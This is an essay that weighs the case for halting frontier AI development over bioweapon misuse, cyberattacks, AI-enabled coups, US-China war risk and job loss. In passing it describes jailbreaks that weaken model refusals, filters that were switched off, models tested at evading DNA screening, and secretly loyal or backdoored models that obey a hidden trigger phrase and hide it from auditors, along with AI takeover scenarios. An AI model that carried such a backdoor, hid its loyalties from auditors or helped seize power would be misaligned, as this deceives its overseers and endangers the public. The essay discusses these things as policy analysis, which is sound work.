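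Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It sold the model to the public with the existing biological safeguards and gave a less restricted version only to vetted users.

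These safeguards have had serious gaps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where most participants used models from several companies, nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information. SecureBio found GPT-5.5's own refusals fairly robust with the outer filters off. But testers could sometimes weaken them by making a request sound benign, and the model sometimes gave part of the answer after refusing.

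In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that no law required the company to act in any of the five cases. These cases involved scientists rather than the novices studied in the trials described above, and a model that barely helps a beginner could still save a trained biologist months of work.

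### What uplift must look like to justify a halt

A halt can prevent only the uplift that future models would add, so the case for a halt depends on uplift growing as models improve. It also depends on safeguards failing, since companies could otherwise sell the new models with the dangerous abilities blocked, and on other controls being too slow or too weak. Those controls include vetting people who get access to the most capable models, developing vaccines, and having DNA manufacturers screen orders for sequences from known pathogens.

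### The case that these conditions hold

The help AI gives potential attackers appears to be growing. Gupta and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams using models from summer 2023 produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams without AI. Two years later, novices with AI were outperforming experts at desk-based tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live disease-causing virus.

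The step from CB-1 to CB-2 could matter more than any so far. Doctors have vaccines or treatments for some known agents, and companies that sell synthetic DNA know which sequences to look for. A new agent might get past both defenses. A halt now would be too late to keep models from reaching CB-1, but it could keep them from reaching CB-2 if no developer has done so yet.

Safeguards would have to work at every company that builds a model capable of enabling catastrophic misuse. If one company publishes a model's weights, users can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Stronger models could also weaken controls that governments are counting on, such as DNA screening. In one of SecureBio's tests, models try to get around this screening, and GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert on the group of tasks that includes that test.

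Governments also cannot easily wait for proof. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). If developers are now improving their models about twice as fast as before, newer models will have replaced the ones tested in a trial like that by the time its results are published.

### The case that they do not

The best laboratory trial didn't show that AI helps novices finish the work, and Amazon's study confirmed no material uplift in biology. Forecasters expected a fivefold uplift, nearly twice the top of Hong and colleagues' plausible range, to only double the risk of an outbreak. Newer models may well be more dangerous, but the claim that they greatly increase the number of capable attackers is still a prediction.

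Existing models already help with known weapons, and a halt on training would leave those models in use. To reduce that danger, governments have to control access to the models or to the materials. Attackers need materials wherever they get their advice, so mandatory DNA screening would also work against people who use published models or no AI. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. According to that analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state weapons program. A halt would do little to stop such a program, since a state can hire experts.

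Companies can also repair a model kept on their own servers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, prompted US export controls on Fable 5, and that Anthropic then brought the model back with a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A law could require such filters and forbid companies to publish the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities. If the law worked and nobody stole the models, it would keep those abilities from outsiders about as well as a halt would, and researchers could keep using new models to design vaccines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also propose keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists without a general halt.

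Advocates of a halt also have to explain why governments could agree to a worldwide halt but not to worldwide DNA screening, which would cost far less. Their best answer is that a halt would require policing fewer companies, while screening has to work at every supplier and detect entirely new agents. That answer is good for new weapons but poor for known ones, because suppliers can already screen for those.

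The argument from misuse therefore best supports a moratorium that starts before any developer reaches CB-2. The conditions for ending it would be clearer than those for a moratorium based on gradual disempowerment. Governments could let training resume once DNA screening was mandatory and reliable, hospitals had protective equipment in reserve, and manufacturers could produce a new vaccine much faster than in 2020. None of these measures requires a stronger AI model. The case for a moratorium weakens if governments can put them in place before any developer reaches CB-2, but there is little evidence on how long the measures would take or when a developer will reach that threshold.

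### A comparison with cyberattacks

In computer security, AI has already given ordinary attackers measurable help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that security teams built to test their own defenses. Its AI agents search a target exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. The NCSC attributes the falling cost largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

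A halt at the frontier would not withdraw any of these. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Cyberattacks meet two of the conditions for a halt, since uplift is growing and safeguards have failed to contain it. They mostly do not meet the third, because defenders have measures that work.

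Defenders can also use AI to repair software quickly. The project that maintains the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Nobody can update human immune systems that quickly. Even for software, David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough.

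Frontier models may soon make the problem worse. On December 1 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). A halt would not remove those two models, but it might delay when criminals can download equally capable ones.

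How well a halt prevented misuse would depend on how far below the frontier it reached. If governments stopped only the leading companies, other developers could catch up to where the leaders had stopped and publish their own models. The low cap on training compute in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make that much harder. Under a looser halt, someone could still train a model with CB-1 abilities and publish it for anyone to run without filters.

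## Halting to prevent a few people from gaining control

A law that kept dangerous models on company servers would protect people from terrorists, but not from the company itself or from a government that took over the servers. With exclusive use of powerful AI, a few executives, officials or generals might seize a country, or rulers already in office might make themselves impossible to remove. Either would be deliberate, unlike gradual disempowerment. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organization Forethought, describes how such coups could happen.

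### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers took Berlin with several thousand troops. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the city's transport and utilities. He gave up within five days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

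AI could remove this limit on power by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Office staff are easier to replace than soldiers, because replacing an army also takes large numbers of drones or robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect exclusive access to advanced AI to help with the slower kind of power grab too, which doesn't require force, by planning political strategy, producing propaganda and finding weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

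Soldiers and officials also have their own loyalties, such as an oath to the constitution or relatives among the protesters. Developers could build an AI system that is loyal to one person, either openly at a president's request or in secret. A secretly loyal model would appear to obey the law and serve its customers while working for a small group. Because a company or an army can run its entire AI workforce as copies of a few models, anyone who corrupted those models would corrupt the whole workforce at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this, especially if AI loyal to them has already replaced the employees who might have reported the plan.

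In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "snap coup" for a sudden seizure of power by whoever controls a superintelligence. They point out that the plotter need not already be in power. An engineer or a hacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the model obey them. A country that won a race to superintelligence might therefore soon have its own government overthrown.

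The plotters' advantage also depends on how much more capable their AI is than everyone else's. Suppose the leading developer is always three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader's best model is about 19% more capable than the rival's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as capable. Nobody knows how much political power such a gap would give the leader, but exclusive access could become more valuable even if no one's lead gets longer.

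### The argument needs AI that obeys

All of these plans fail if the AI doesn't do what the plotters tell it to. In their survey of expert opinion, Amadori and colleagues distinguish people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world from those who expect superintelligence to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Both groups expect rapid progress and enormously powerful systems, but they disagree about whether the operators will keep control.

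The takeover argument depends on nobody being able to make a superintelligence reliably obedient, while the coup argument depends on plotters being able to do so, at least for the systems they use. Someone who doesn't know which is right can still worry about both, but can't just add the risks. Suppose there is an even chance that engineers will learn to make AI obedient, a 10% chance of a coup if they do, and a 10% chance of an AI takeover if they don't. Each outcome then has a 5% chance overall, so the total risk is 10% rather than 20%.

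It also follows that progress in alignment, which would normally be a reason to end a halt, makes a coup more feasible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that people can support restraint out of concern about AI-fueled concentrations of power as well as about alignment. But people concerned about concentrations of power would need a different condition for ending the halt.

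An attempted coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because plotters have to trust their AI with the seizure of power and can't easily have people keep watch over it at the same time. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* grants that if the AI instead handed the country to the person who gave the order, this would be a sign that alignment was working.

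### Would superintelligence give anyone power?

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that anyone could keep power won with superintelligence. He wants governments to prevent companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, can do almost any cognitive task, and matches or exceeds top human ability. Above all, he wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which could be very capable but would remain under human control.

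Aguirre argues that companies and governments are racing because each believes that intelligence brings power and trusts itself to use that power well. He thinks superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do. Commanding a superintelligence would be harder still, he says, like "a fern controlling General Motors", even if GM's bylaws told it to do what the fern wanted. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the system it controls has ways to vary.

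These comparisons make it plausible that a ruler wouldn't understand what his AI was doing, but they don't show that he would lose power over other people. A fern can't give General Motors instructions, but a dictator can tell an AI to have his opponents arrested, and if the AI served him, he wouldn't need to understand the details. The claim that superintelligence absorbs power therefore depends on alignment remaining unsolved, or on rulers slowly handing over decisions they no longer understand.

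Aguirre's conclusion holds even if he is wrong about this. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, argues that AI would concentrate power in the corporations or governments that control it, or in itself if humans do not control it. Most people would lose power either way, and neither outcome has to be sudden.

But the disagreement greatly affects whether a halt could happen. If superintelligence would take power from presidents and chief executives, they have a selfish reason to stop it, and Aguirre can hope to persuade them. If it would obey them, a halt needs the cooperation of the people who stand to gain most from continuing to develop it.

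A coup might not require superintelligence. The AI only has to replace enough officials and soldiers, and it might be able to do that while people could still control it. This affects how low a halt's limits need to be. Aguirre proposes a cap on training compute that would start at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, along with a limit on how fast models can run. He admits that unless such limits are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. For those systems he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were at fault. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. The threat of a trial would do little to deter someone who expects to control the courts, so a halt meant to prevent coups would need a lower cap than his. Even with a lower cap, police could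 go on using existing models for surveillance.

### What narrower rules could do

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who expects it to lead to either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available remedies would fail. If one company dominates the AI market, for instance, governments can use antitrust law. According to the coup argument, remedies could fail because elections and court rulings restrain a ruler only if officials, police and soldiers carry them out, and AI could let a ruler govern without their support. But this would happen at a late stage, and governments could act well before then.

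Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, checks for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of the most advanced capabilities, but not a halt. The rules against seizing power are more realistic if AI is obedient, as the coup argument assumes, because engineers who can make a model reliably obey one person can probably also make it reliably refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Aguirre notes that ChatGPT won't design poisons even for an OpenAI employee, though he suspects the company has more obedient models for internal use.

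Outsiders would therefore have to check which models a company really uses and whether those models have a hidden loyalty. Auditors could examine the training data, review records of who changed the model, and test how it behaves in staged coup attempts. None of these checks is certain to work. A backdoor can stay inactive until someone types a particular phrase, which a tester is unlikely to guess.

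Sharing access to the models would take away the plotters' exclusive advantage, since legislators, judges and opposition parties could use the same ones as the president. Publishing the weights would spread access furthest, but users could then remove the safeguards against bioweapons. *Engineering the future* also argues that publishing them probably wouldn't spread power very far, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. A company could provide access while keeping the weights on its own servers, but this wouldn't help if the company kept its best model to itself.

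Aguirre has further suggestions for spreading power. Governments or nonprofits could develop AI for the public, and a public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to everyone. People could have AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's. He proposes all of these in addition to a halt on the most powerful systems, which he considers the first and most important step. These measures would mainly reduce the economic power of AI companies and would do little to stop a general from staging a coup.

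Rules for armies and police forces would address that danger more directly. A legislature could forbid AI from controlling weapons inside the country and allow only human officers to make arrests. It could also require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and require the government to buy from several suppliers so that no single company could redirect every system at once. Companies could keep training new models under all of these rules.

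People plotting a coup might control the institutions that enforce the rules. A president who already has a capable military AI can break a rule about its use with one order on the day of the coup. To break a halt, he would first have to train a model, which could take months in data centers that other people could detect. That delay is the best reason to prefer a halt to a rule about use, but it exists only if the halt begins before anyone has a model capable enough for a coup.

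### The power a halt needs

Somebody must have the power to enforce a halt. Supporters sometimes leave this out when they describe a halt as a short delay in exchange for a large reduction in risk. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, using company reports, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Officials would also interview researchers to check that they weren't working on forbidden topics, which could affect tens of thousands of people.

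A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, which could last for decades. Scher and colleagues deliberately let a small number of parties change the rules so that the council can respond quickly, but this would also leave very few governments able to block a bad decision.

Aguirre's plan looks gentler. He says a handful of chip companies could do most of the verification without intrusive surveillance, and that monitoring could be limited to automatic reports on chip use, with no access to data or models. But the chips he describes could also report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, and stop working unless a "governor", by default the chip seller, kept renewing their license. He concedes in a footnote that at the national level such a system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", though he considers this much safer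 than nationalizing the most powerful AI itself.

An official with these powers could license a friendly company's data center and refuse a critic's, or cut off an opposition party's AI services during an election. Governments could also secretly train models that nobody else was legally allowed to match. A halt with an exemption for national security would let them do so openly. It would give them exclusive access, which makes a coup easier, so such a halt could be worse than no halt for someone who mainly fears a coup.

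A halt can also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Under the draft treaty, companies that already owned models above the training cap could keep selling them, while newcomers couldn't legally train their own. A cap at the current frontier would let rivals catch up, which would spread power more widely but also spread dangerous abilities.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, warned that a pause could raise the chance of a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AI systems suddenly improve and gain immense power. This could happen if chips became cheaper and more plentiful during the pause and developers used them all as soon as it ended. The controls on chips and research that Scher and colleagues propose would make such a jump less likely, but they are also the parts of the plan that give officials the most power.

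### Which course concentrates power more?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system they propose, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted, perhaps 1 to 10 people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They expect shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency to reduce abuse under a halt.

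This reply is a minor part of their own case because they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence obedient. It matters far more to someone who has set takeover aside and expects AI to obey.

Control over chips lets officials forbid things, but they still need people to inspect data centers, make arrests and pay taxes, and those people can refuse, as Berlin's civil servants did in 1920. An obedient AI workforce could free officials from that dependence. Governments have controlled enriched uranium for decades, and many have remained democratic. Controlling computing is more dangerous, however, because newspapers and political parties depend on it.

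Scher and colleagues make a good case against leaving AI companies alone, but a weaker case for preferring a halt to audits, shared access and limits on military AI. Those measures would also make it harder for ten people to control everything, and they would create much less new power over everyone else than a halt would. To justify a halt, its supporters would have to show that AI capable of supporting a coup is likely to arrive before legislatures can put those measures into effect. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic makes that more plausible, but benchmarks don't measure how close AI is to replacing an army or a civil service.

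The design of the halt also matters. Aguirre mentions that chips could require signed permission from several governors, such as any three of five. No single government or company could then approve a forbidden training run, and no two of them could cut off a rival. This would work only if the governors were independent of one another and the rules also applied to governments' own projects.

Someone would also have to decide when to end the halt. Reasonable conditions for ending it would include reliable audits for secret loyalties, access to the best models for courts and legislatures, and laws that keep people in charge of domestic policing. Scher and colleagues suggest world leaders might require progress on power concentration before lifting the restrictions. If those leaders also ran the halt, they would be deciding whether to give up their own control over the chips.

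## Halting by mutual agreement to avoid a war over AI

A government that could use AI to dominate its own citizens might also use it to dominate other countries, and those countries could start a war to prevent that. They wouldn't need AI weapons, since ordinary missiles can destroy a data center. If the rivals all stopped advancing AI, they would have much less reason to attack each other over it.

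### Why a rival's lead could cause a war

The United States and China deter each other from nuclear attack because neither can be sure of destroying all the other's weapons in a first strike. Deterrence therefore depends on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could locate them or design missile defenses that could stop a retaliatory strike. They call the result a strategic monopoly, in which one state could do as it liked with the others. A lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, would leave nuclear deterrence intact but still let its owner subdue rivals.

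According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect a lead in AI to bring this kind of power believe that AI able to do AI research would widen a small lead until nobody could catch up. They believe the leader would then use its better AI to build better weapons. Amadori and colleagues give examples of these weapons, including massive drone swarms and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Their sources for these examples include *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND.

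Turning AI into weapons could take much longer than improving the AI. A cyberattack needs little beyond software, but a missile shield would require building thousands of interceptors. In the meantime, a rival could build more missiles or copy the technology. Some people who expect AI to give one side dominance reply that robot factories would make the interceptors quickly.

Countries could go to war over an AI lead that would never have been decisive. Mitre and Predd list instability as one of their five problems and argue that the race could cause it even if no one ever builds human-level AI, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons of mass destruction, but American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of them.

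A state that expects to be helpless in two years also has a reason to fight while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Leaders with a strong motive for preventive war can still decide against it, as the US did before China tested its first bomb in 1964.

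### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a monopoly through AI, so it would have little to gain from trying. Their name for this arrangement is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could start with spying and with covert attacks that make a training run fail or produce a disappointing model. If these didn't work, a state could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The developer could do little to protect itself. Putting a large data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage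 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that a rival doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, which would help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

This strategy is not a halt, because it sets no point at which developers must stop, and each state decides for itself which foreign projects are too dangerous. States can go on improving their models as long as their rivals tolerate it, and Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to compete in making chips and adopting AI weapons. The threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

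Deterrence of this kind also requires harder judgments than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, but a state that wants to prevent an AI monopoly has to attack a research project before it succeeds, based on a guess about what the project will become. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. If the agency overestimated a project, its government could start an unnecessary war.

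An agreed limit would involve less guesswork, but Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. This is a good objection to an unverified promise, but the inspections they recommend for their own strategy would also make a moratorium easier to verify.

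### When would both states choose to pause?

Even a verifiable moratorium needs governments that want one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when pausing would serve a state's own interests. (Aguirre, whose proposal for limits on AI appeared in the previous section, is a co-author.)

In the model, each of two states either races toward superintelligence or pauses. A state that pauses can still develop superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk of losing control of it. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control, which harms both states. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1 and as much as the winner if *W* is 0. The harm from losing control is *C*, measured relative to the value of a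 safe win.

A state's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the chance that the state's own superintelligence would be safe and *r* is the same chance for its rival. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

Racing against a state that pauses also multiplies the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. With moderate uncertainty, the odds roughly double. Two evenly matched states would each have a 50% chance if they made the same choice, but a state that raced alone would have a 68% chance. If *C* is 1, the formula gives these payoffs:

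| | Rival pauses (*W* = 1) | Rival races (*W* = 1) | Rival pauses (*W* = 0.3) | Rival races (*W* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| **State races** | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), a state does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. If the rival pauses, pausing earns slightly more than racing, because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the risk of catastrophe. Both states prefer the mutual pause, but each will choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same.

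The result depends on *C*, how bad the states think it would be to lose control. Whatever the rival does, racing is the better choice if *C* is below about 0.76, and pausing is better if it is above about 2.16. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect low values, since officials who regard defeat by a rival as intolerable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite the safety institutes that several countries have founded and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But none of these steps stopped anyone from training a model, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

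With a small winner's advantage (*W* = 0.3), pausing is better for any positive *C*, whatever the rival does. The loser still gets most of the benefits, so neither state has much reason to gamble.

A mutual pause is harder to reach when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 80% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and *W* and *C* are both 1. The leader should pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The rival should race, because cutting corners gives it a better chance of overtaking. To get its rival to pause too, the leader might have to promise it a share of the benefits, which would reduce *W*.

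In the model, a pause is also temporary. The 0.50 for a mutual pause includes an even chance of eventually winning the race safely. A permanent prohibition would remove that chance for both states.

### If the catastrophe is a war

These figures don't apply directly to an argument that sets AI takeover aside, because *C* is the harm from losing control of AI rather than from a war. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers about very bad outcomes from AI, and nobody has a comparable estimate for a war between the United States and China.

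But the model is easy to adapt. Suppose that AI reliably obeys its owners, that the winner takes everything, and that whenever at least one state races, there is a 15% chance of a war that would destroy the prize and cost each state as much as a victory would have been worth. If its rival pauses, a state then gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.43 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0.12 by pausing and 0.28 by racing.

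A state does better to race if its rival is racing, however terrible a war would be. The rival has already created the danger of war, so pausing alone only makes the state's own defeat more likely. This could change if war were much more likely when both states race than when only one does. Fear of war therefore gives a state good reason to join a mutual halt, but little reason to stop alone.

The argument also depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is slow, the loser has time to catch up, so the winner's advantage is probably small. That makes a halt easier to agree on but also less necessary, because the states have less to fight over. The argument from war is strongest for people who expect rapid progress but no sudden takeover, because they think AI will obey. People who don't expect a takeover because they think progress will be slow have less reason to fear a war, unless governments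 wrongly believe that a small lead is decisive. In that case, better information about each other's projects might prevent the war while requiring governments to give up much less than a halt would.

### How an agreement could fail

The more decisive a lead would be, the less cheating either side can tolerate. Inspectors can count the chips in data centers they know about, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, but they can't easily detect a better algorithm, which might let a small hidden project match a large one. In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets. Verification can be imperfect as long as it detects any project large enough to matter while the other side still has time to respond.

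An agreement that collapsed could leave both sides in more danger than before. If a cap on training let the weaker state catch up, the two would be evenly matched when the halt ended, and Roussel and colleagues find that both states are most likely to race when they are evenly matched. Each side might also have stockpiled chips during the halt. A government that announced its withdrawal would warn its rival that a race was about to start, and the rival might strike at once. A long notice period and a limit on chip stockpiles would reduce this danger, but only if the withdrawing state respected them.

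Enforcing a halt could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties unless someone threatens force, and a state that makes such a threat may have to act on it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 even though Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspections. A strike on an American or Chinese data center would be far more dangerous, because the target country could respond with nuclear weapons. Governments could instead punish smaller violations with sanctions or cut off the supply of chips, but those measures might be too slow if the violator expected to finish the banned system within months.

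States might attack each other's data centers even without an agreement, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume in their own strategy. If states agreed to a halt with a clear limit, each government would at least know which projects its rival would treat as a threat. They would lose this advantage if the limit was vague or the inspectors disagreed about whether a project had crossed it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

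The United States and China have not come close to such an agreement. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis*.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes short statements that the governments published afterwards. Both promised a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. The Chinese statement called it AI. Berkowitz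 adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

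US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim about what Trump and Xi agreed. He told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

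None of these commitments limits how capable a model either country may build. A communication channel could still prevent a war caused by a mistake, such as one government blaming the other for an accident at a data center. It would help less if a government had correctly concluded that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Keeping humans involved in military decisions wouldn't stop a preventive war, since presidents and generals would choose to start it.

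## Halting to protect jobs and workers' bargaining power

AI could put people out of work even if nobody misused it. People who want a halt for this reason make three arguments. The first is that AI could displace workers faster than they can find or train for other jobs. The second is that the owners of AI companies and of the firms that use AI could keep most of the gains. The third is that people may lose political leverage once nobody needs their labor. A generous payment to every displaced worker would answer the second argument but not the third.

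### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed US evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups.

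Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

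The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It appears mostly in occupations where people have AI do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with a task.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) caution that they can't say how much of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers AI caused. The gap shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9 when they account for how many people in each occupation went to college. Some of the gap also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

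Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found less sign of harm in the US government's monthly household survey. They looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, because unemployment in this group normally peaks in summer. The group's unemployment rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. Both studies could be right if graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other ones, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that such moves make up for only part of the loss.

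In France, too, employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Layoffs are easier to count, but it is harder to tell whether AI caused them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. The count misses jobs that companies never advertised, and it may include cuts that companies would have made without AI. A separate monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October.

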